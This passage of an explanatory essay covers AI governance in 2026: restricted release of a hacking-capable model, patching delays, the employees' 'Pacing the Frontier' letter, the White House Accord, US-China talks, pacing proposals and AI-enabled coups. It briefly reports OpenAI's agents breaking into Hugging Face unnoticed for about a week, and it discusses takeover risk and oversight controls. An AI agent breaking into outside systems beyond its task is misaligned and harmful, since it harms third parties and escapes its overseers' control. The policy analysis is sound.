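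Holding Mythos Preview back therefore gave defenders a lead of roughly five months, perhaps slightly more, because some partners had used it for several weeks before the announcement. According to Blanco, who cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. But victims often cannot tell which tools an attacker used, so the lack of known cases after five or six weeks is only mildly reassuring.

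### Users have to install the fixes

A fix protects users only once they install it, and Anthropic notes that its count of 629 does not measure how many have done so. Some organisations update their computers within days, but others cannot switch off a machine that runs a water plant, or depend on equipment whose manufacturer no longer exists.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that attackers get a comparable model 143 days after 7 April, and that a maintainer takes 14 days to fix a flaw after hearing of it. Every 30 days after that, half of the quick users who still lack the fix install it. Among slow users, the same share takes 180 days. These installation rates are invented.

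| When the maintainer hears of the flaw | Quick users still exposed | Slow users still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| On 7 April | 5% | 61% |
| 90 days later | 41% | 86% |

The lead protects quick users well if the report reaches the maintainer immediately, but it does little for slow users either way. In the middle of the range, a few extra days can make a large difference. If Z.ai had not waited two weeks, 56% of the quick users in the second row would have been exposed instead of 41%.

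Within a single organisation, installing fixes is close to a weakest-link task. An organisation that updates each of its 100 computers with 99% reliability has only a 37% chance of updating them all. Good security limits what an intruder can do from one computer, so a missed update need not be a disaster, but each organisation has to do that work for itself too.

By November Anthropic no longer expected flaws to stay secret for long. Researchers who find a flaw usually give its maintainer 90 days before publishing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Garrity's figures are consistent with this. The number of flaws that Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from two in early September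 to 1,670 in early November, although some of these duplicates may be older because Anthropic updates the list in large batches.

A shorter deadline pressures slow maintainers, but it also exposes users who take even longer to update. Anthropic will agree on longer periods for software that is hard to replace, such as software in critical infrastructure. This is sensible, but the most important systems may stay vulnerable longest as a result.

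### The argument that restraint by a few cannot last

Nick Bostrom, whose image of children with a bomb appeared in the 2014 debate, made a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anybody can make a nuclear weapon from common materials. If physics had worked that way, a pact like Szilard's could only have delayed the disaster until somebody else made the same discovery.

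Bostrom thinks three features of the present world would make a black ball so dangerous. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns. No authority can reliably stop states from harming the common good. And people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

The last point depends partly on how many people have access. If one person in ten million would use a destructive tool, a group of 1,000 trusted users has a 0.01% chance of including such a person, while a group of 100 million would include about ten. A lab can also choose its first 1,000 users carefully, but nobody chooses who uses a model after an open-weight release.

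Hacking ability like Mythos's is not a black ball by Bostrom's definition, which requires harm about as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or halving world economic output for more than a decade. Anthropic cites a rough estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, which is less than half a percent of world output. Unlike with a homemade nuclear weapon, people can usually recover from a cyberattack, and defenders can use the same models to repair their systems.

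Bostrom's remedies are much stronger policing, including surveillance that could catch someone in the act, and much stronger global governance. Both remedies need capable institutions far beyond the leading labs, and he acknowledges that both could enable tyranny. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a competent minority is enough, but not necessarily to prefer an open and decentralised society.

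The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan propose a less drastic form of breadth in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to reform institutions. Resilience means the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whoever causes it. It does not depend on any lab holding back, so it still works after a lab that refuses to hold back publishes a model.

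They also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. Mythos Preview fits this pattern, because checking and fixing software flaws and installing the fixes took much longer than finding the flaws. Attackers may also be slow to reorganise around new tools, which would be good news and might explain why no known disaster followed GLM-5.3. But a small criminal group can change its methods faster than a hospital can replace its computers. If the pace depends on organisations, building resilience will also be slow, and somebody has to gain time for it.

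### What a lead can buy for everyone

The best argument for the few is that society does not always have to become competent to benefit from their work. Firefox normally updates itself, so when Mozilla fixed 271 flaws, its users were soon safer without knowing the flaws existed. A fix to open-source code can likewise protect every product that includes that code, once the manufacturers send out an update. The few could do more by making updates automatic where they are not, since that removes the step at which most users fail.

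The polio vaccine still had to reach every country, and software fixes likewise have to reach the systems that need them. Some software updates automatically, but much of the equipment in power grids, water systems and transport does not. Its owners have to install the fixes, and many lack the staff and money.

Anthropic reached these owners late. It started with some of the richest technology companies in the world, which was reasonable because so many others use their products. It introduced a programme for defenders of critical infrastructure on 8 October, about six weeks after GLM-5.3's parameters became public. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

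More money for AI will only partly help. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for using Claude to secure open-source software. Credits can pay for more scans and draft fixes, but too few people can check them. The Hacker News cites two security companies' findings that AI-written fixes can introduce new flaws, so maintainers cannot accept them unchecked.

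Restricting Mythos Preview was also easier than handling some other AI dangers would be. Its makers recognised the danger before release, and defenders could use the same model too. A model that helped somebody design a disease would be harder to defend against, because that might require new vaccines, stockpiles and hospital beds. Controlling a misaligned AI would also be harder, because nobody has a list of flaws to work through.

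A lead of this kind has to be regained with each generation of models. By October Anthropic was offering vetted defenders a newer model, Mythos 5.1. The defenders have to deal with the flaws it finds, on top of the old backlog, before open-weight models catch up with it. If those models stay four to seven months behind, they will catch up by about May 2027, but AISI is uncertain whether the gap will stay the same.

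## Attempts at joint restraint in 2026: employees, companies and governments

A lab that has to regain its lead with every generation of models can gain only a few months at a time. To gain more time, some of the people building those models asked the American government in the summer of 2026 to make it possible to slow every lab at once.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then speed up until nobody understood or controlled the results. They added that society might need time to respond, but that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

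Mowshowitz reprints the full letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers end with a single request, that the American government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved that day has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz quotes an early count by company, which takes staff numbers from LinkedIn:

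| Company | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Senior researchers signed more often than other staff, and no one from xAI signed. Not signing is weak evidence of disagreement, since many of the employees counted do not work on research and the letter was a day old when they were counted. Still, about nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return, compared with one in thirty here. The signatories in 2023 also threatened to leave, while this letter contained no threat.

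OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, so it was partly a company position as well as an appeal from staff. Endorsing it was easy for the companies because it required nothing of them at the time.

The Decoder pointed out that the signers also wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Another signer on OpenAI's staff opposed stopping and looked forward to many superintelligences living alongside people. Dean Ball, who had joined the company, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

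Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks", because readers could take it to mean agents breaking out of test environments, while signers could mean the replacement of humanity.

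Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous and thinks it had to be, because plainer wording would have lost signatures. But an official who accepts a vague request commits to little. The letter worked better as evidence of concern inside the labs than as guidance to the government on what to build.

### Why the companies turned to the government

Competition makes it hard for any lab to slow down alone. The labs want a neutral, government-backed body that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, according to experts Nolan (2026) consulted for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

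The labs cannot easily make such a deal in private. Geoff Penington, who signed the letter at OpenAI, named antitrust as one of the difficulties. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat agreements to limit output as one of the clearest violations. An agreement to train smaller models or delay the release of better ones could look very much like an agreement to limit output.

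Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. No court has ruled on a pact to pace AI development, but a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against joining one.

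The law still allows other kinds of cooperation. Companies can usually share safety methods and develop technical standards. They can also lobby together, so a joint appeal to Washington is legally much safer than a joint promise to slow down. Each company can respond to what it sees a rival do, too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms stopped without a contract because each could see at once when the other had stopped.

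*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is an attempt to build on this. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause similar work until suitable precautions were in place. The proposal has four versions: developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause, accept the findings of one shared auditor, or be required by law to pause. The voluntary version carries the least legal risk but does the least to reduce the pressure to race. The second and third come closest to the agreements that antitrust law restricts, and the proposal names that law as an obstacle.

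*Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreement on the principle was therefore already widespread in 2023, but nobody could make it safe for a company to act on it.

In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the labs to work together until research on alignment and safety had caught up. In their letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published, they described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Employees had asked the government to organise a slowdown, whereas these legislators asked the companies. Congress could end this deadlock by exempting a pacing agreement from competition law or by imposing the limits itself.

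### The White House Accord

The federal government could already hold models back. Nolan reports that over the summer it had Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. It did this case by case, with few published rules.

On 29 September President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight the companies accepted. The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

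| Layer | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop models from hacking or entering systems unexpectedly | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Form it by 31 December |
| External auditor | Check the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December |
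| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei calls it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credits the companies with accepting responsibility.

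Leading labs already had many of the controls in the accord before they signed it, and those controls sometimes failed (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). OpenAI had both monitoring software and a board committee in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The second layer is the most useful addition, because it makes someone responsible for noticing that the software is switched off for the most dangerous tests.

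Each company will hire its own auditor, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. If the companies also write their own minimum standards, the six auditors may check different things. The Montreal Protocol took effect only once its members covered most of the market, and it penalised countries that stayed out. The accord has no such threshold or penalty. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, nor did any Chinese lab.

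None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance. They could help with such a limit later, since auditors already working inside the labs could also check whether a lab is keeping to it.

### The incident channel with China

The American and Chinese governments had taken a small first step of their own shortly before the accord. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents affecting national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump was resisting calls to slow AI at the time, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up.

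After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their nearly identical statements. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some analysts valued the working groups because they might keep problems from escalating.

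People have compared the channel to the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

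The July break-in suggests that a hotline between governments would be useful, but that its speed would depend on how quickly each lab notices what its own agents are doing. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Chinese investigators might well have suspected the American government, and a quick explanation could have calmed them. But Washington could not have offered one for about a week after the attack peaked, because OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

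Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks together.

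### What a few officials could order

Within about a week of the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four measures that the US government could impose on American companies. The group thinks officials could begin with almost no preparation, though some measures might need Congress. It suggests starting with the simplest measure and then choosing between the second and third.

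The simplest form of joint restraint is a temporary stop. Companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, which would leave none for training new ones. They would keep earning money, and an auditor could check compliance fairly easily. A company could still prepare training data before the stop began, and its staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

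The second measure divides up the computing power instead. A company might have to use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. It would also have to promise not to train on its customers' data, or it could turn customer use into a form of research.

A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because much work is both. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish nearly everything they do with the safety share. A company that hid capabilities research there would fund the work alone and give its competitors the results. The group still expects some leakage, equivalent to another 5% for capabilities. It would start with a safety share of only about 5% and raise it once the rules worked. However, companies may keep their best code out of published experiments, and they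 would then learn less about their best models from the safety research.

Under the third measure, companies could use only older models to help with AI research, perhaps those trained at least nine months earlier. Like Anthropic's 14-day wait, this slows progress most when models are improving fastest, so people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should expect to lose little by accepting the rule. The rule would also let the public use a new model before a lab could use it to build the next one.

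The fourth measure would have the government cap each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, as estimated by independent assessors with the same access as employees. A company could advance quickly while it had strong evidence of safety but would otherwise have to stop. The AI Futures Project considers this the best system if officials run it well.

The group expects substantial danger even then. In its worked example, it assumes that at full speed AI would go from automating all programming to surpassing the best human experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of a takeover. It supposes that good regulation could reduce this to about 40% without letting China get ahead, and suggests limiting the takeover risk from each of three companies to roughly 1% a month.

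If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, there would be a 42% chance that at least one caused a disaster, close to the 40% target. But pacing is meant to lengthen this period. Over 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a 60% chance, and keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of about 0.6%. American aviation rules, which the AI Futures Project mentions for comparison, allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours.

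A risk limit also gives the assessors wide discretion. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. That is a realistic worry in a country where, according to Basu, the president's supporters treat Amodei as a bogeyman. A fixed share of computing power is cruder but applies equally to everyone, and cheating is easier to prove.

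All four measures rely on relatively few people: officials willing to give the order and auditors able to see what happens inside perhaps half a dozen companies. Most of society would not have to understand AI for the measures to work, though voters would have to keep tolerating the drawbacks.

### A year at home or many years with China

Pacing proposals differ in how many governments have to agree and how much time they could gain. Amodei recommends a 60- to 90-day wait, which would need only an American law, though he has also called for coordination between governments. The wait would end on a fixed date regardless of what had been learned. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits that depend on adequate safeguards. Those limits could last indefinitely if evidence of adequate safeguards never came, and their strength depends on who decides what is adequate.

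The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation. Countries would publish all their AI research, which would discourage secret races and make cheating easier to detect. They could alter AI hardware so that it runs existing models but cannot train new ones. Unused hardware would build up under the deal, and if the deal collapsed, each side could use its stock to race faster than before. *Plan A* therefore includes a threat of "mutually assured compute destruction", meant to keep either side from gaining from a collapse.

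MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 that goes further. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, monitor smaller ones, and require owners of even modest clusters of AI chips to register them. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times the proposed limit. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Members could go as far as sabotage or military force against countries that refused to join and continued the banned work.

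| Proposal | Who has to agree | What it limits | Time it might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | American lawmakers | Use of new models in capabilities research | Months |
| AI Futures Project's domestic measures | The American government | Computing power, AI used in research, or estimated risk | About a year |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The United States and China, then others | AI development on all sides | Years, perhaps decades |
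| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China, then others | Large training runs and dangerous research | As long as the treaty lasts |

The main dispute is whether restraint within the United States can provide enough time. Amodei estimates that the United States leads China by 6 to 12 months, and his proposals for American law fit within that lead. They rest on his view that another year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

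The AI Futures Project starts from a similar American lead of four to eight months, close to what AISI and others measured for hacking ability. It thinks domestic pacing could gain somewhat more time than that, because Chinese labs make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American discoveries. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. Pacing could lengthen the lead if companies used the time to make their models harder to steal. But after roughly a year, the United States would have to speed up again or let China overtake it.

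The group's own numbers show why it does not consider a year enough. If a year of careful work cut the chance of disaster from 75% to 40%, and each further year cut the remaining risk by the same proportion, two years would leave about 21%. Reaching 1% would take nearly seven years. Progress may not be so steady. As Amodei's talk of a gold mine suggests, a single discovery could make alignment much easier, or research could stall once the easy problems are solved.

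Both sides are relying on judgement, because nobody has measured how much safety a year of research produces. Amodei's evidence is that researchers can now study, in working models, problems they could only imagine in 2023. The AI Futures Project combines a model of how AI speeds up research with its members' estimates of how hard alignment will be. Someone unsure which side is right has a reason to want the option of a longer slowdown, because a government can end a slowdown early if the research goes well but cannot easily extend it after the lead has gone.

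That option requires China's participation, which American domestic measures might help to secure. China might follow the American example for its own safety, and American officials would learn how to run a pacing system before negotiating one. An international system would be harder to enforce, because a state could hide hardware and tamper with monitoring equipment in ways that a company probably would not.

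Dean Ball thinks the United States and China are the only countries needed to begin with. Nearly all frontier labs are in one or the other, so a coalition of two might be enough, far fewer than the ozone treaty needed. At the end of 2026 the more obvious obstacle was in Washington. Trump's reason for not slowing down was that China would catch up, yet Xi was publicly asking for joint work on safety. Such a request is easy to make, and China has not said which limits or inspections it would accept, but a formal American proposal would have been one way to find out.

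### Who gets to set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, objects to letting the chief executive of a leading company set the pace. His objection holds even if the executive is right about the danger. Nobody elected Amodei, and his company has a lot of money at stake. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A law that Anthropic helps to write might burden its rivals more than itself. European producers had a similar suspicion about DuPont in 1986.

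Some people building AI share the worry. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the letter, wrote that democratic processes should decide the pace of progress, and that the public cannot decide without better information about what the labs are doing. He wanted to start with stronger transparency rules.

A defender of Amodei can reply that he is asking legislators for a law, which they are free to refuse or change. Without a law, the public doesn't get to decide either, since a few companies already set the pace by racing. But this reply works only if the law gives real authority to someone outside the labs. A pact among chief executives, or a voluntary accord they can interpret for themselves, does not answer the objection.

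Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned of a graver danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. In the past, anyone attempting this needed soldiers, officials and other workers, many of whom could refuse. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how powerful refusal can be. AI that could do these workers' jobs would remove that protection.

They identify three ways it could happen. An organisation's leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Somebody could secretly build a loyalty into AI systems that many others use, including an army. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

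The third is the most awkward for a competent minority. If three labs and a few officials hold the only advanced systems and decide when others may have them, they may be better placed to take power than anyone would be in a more open race. Yudkowsky's ideal project, with its two-year lead and strict secrecy, would be an extreme case. Even if its first leaders were trustworthy, their successors might not be.

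Davidson and his co-authors propose that companies and governments adopt clear rules against such uses, let outside experts check models for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful capabilities among several bodies that can watch one another. They do not conclude that everyone should have every model. Their proposals are compatible with pacing, and some pacing measures would help. The nine-month rule would let the public use new models before a lab could use them to speed up its own research, so no lab could get far ahead in private. Outsiders would also learn more about what the labs can do from published safety research.

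Racing doesn't protect against a coup either. The winner of a fast race may also get sole access to the best AI, and courts and legislatures would have less time to respond. The risk of a coup is therefore a reason to judge a pacing plan by who can inspect it and who can overrule the people running it, as well as by how many days it gains.

### Public opinion and the law in December 2026

Politicians who wanted to slow AI would probably have had public support. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed. In a poll that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or at all. Both surveys came before the Hugging Face break-in. Neither included a question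 about what people would give up for a slowdown, so the results are better evidence of the direction of opinion than of its strength.

The Future of Life Institute also organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Requiring public buy-in directly addresses objections like Karpf's. But the statement included no test for whether either condition had been met, a weakness it shares with the 2015 statement on gene-edited babies.

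American law has changed less than opinion has. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither state limits how fast AI may advance. The lawmakers behind these statutes evidently thought them insufficient, since they also asked the labs to pace themselves. Federal policy has mostly moved in the opposite direction. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among Trump's achievements a December 2025 order against the "inconsistent and costly" burden of differing state laws.

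According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. But those measures are audits and controls, and Trump has resisted new safety rules of any kind. The next president takes office in January 2029. The AI Futures Project wants aggressive pacing to begin by the time AI can fully automate programming. In August, its members' median estimates for when that will happen ranged from 2027 to 2030.
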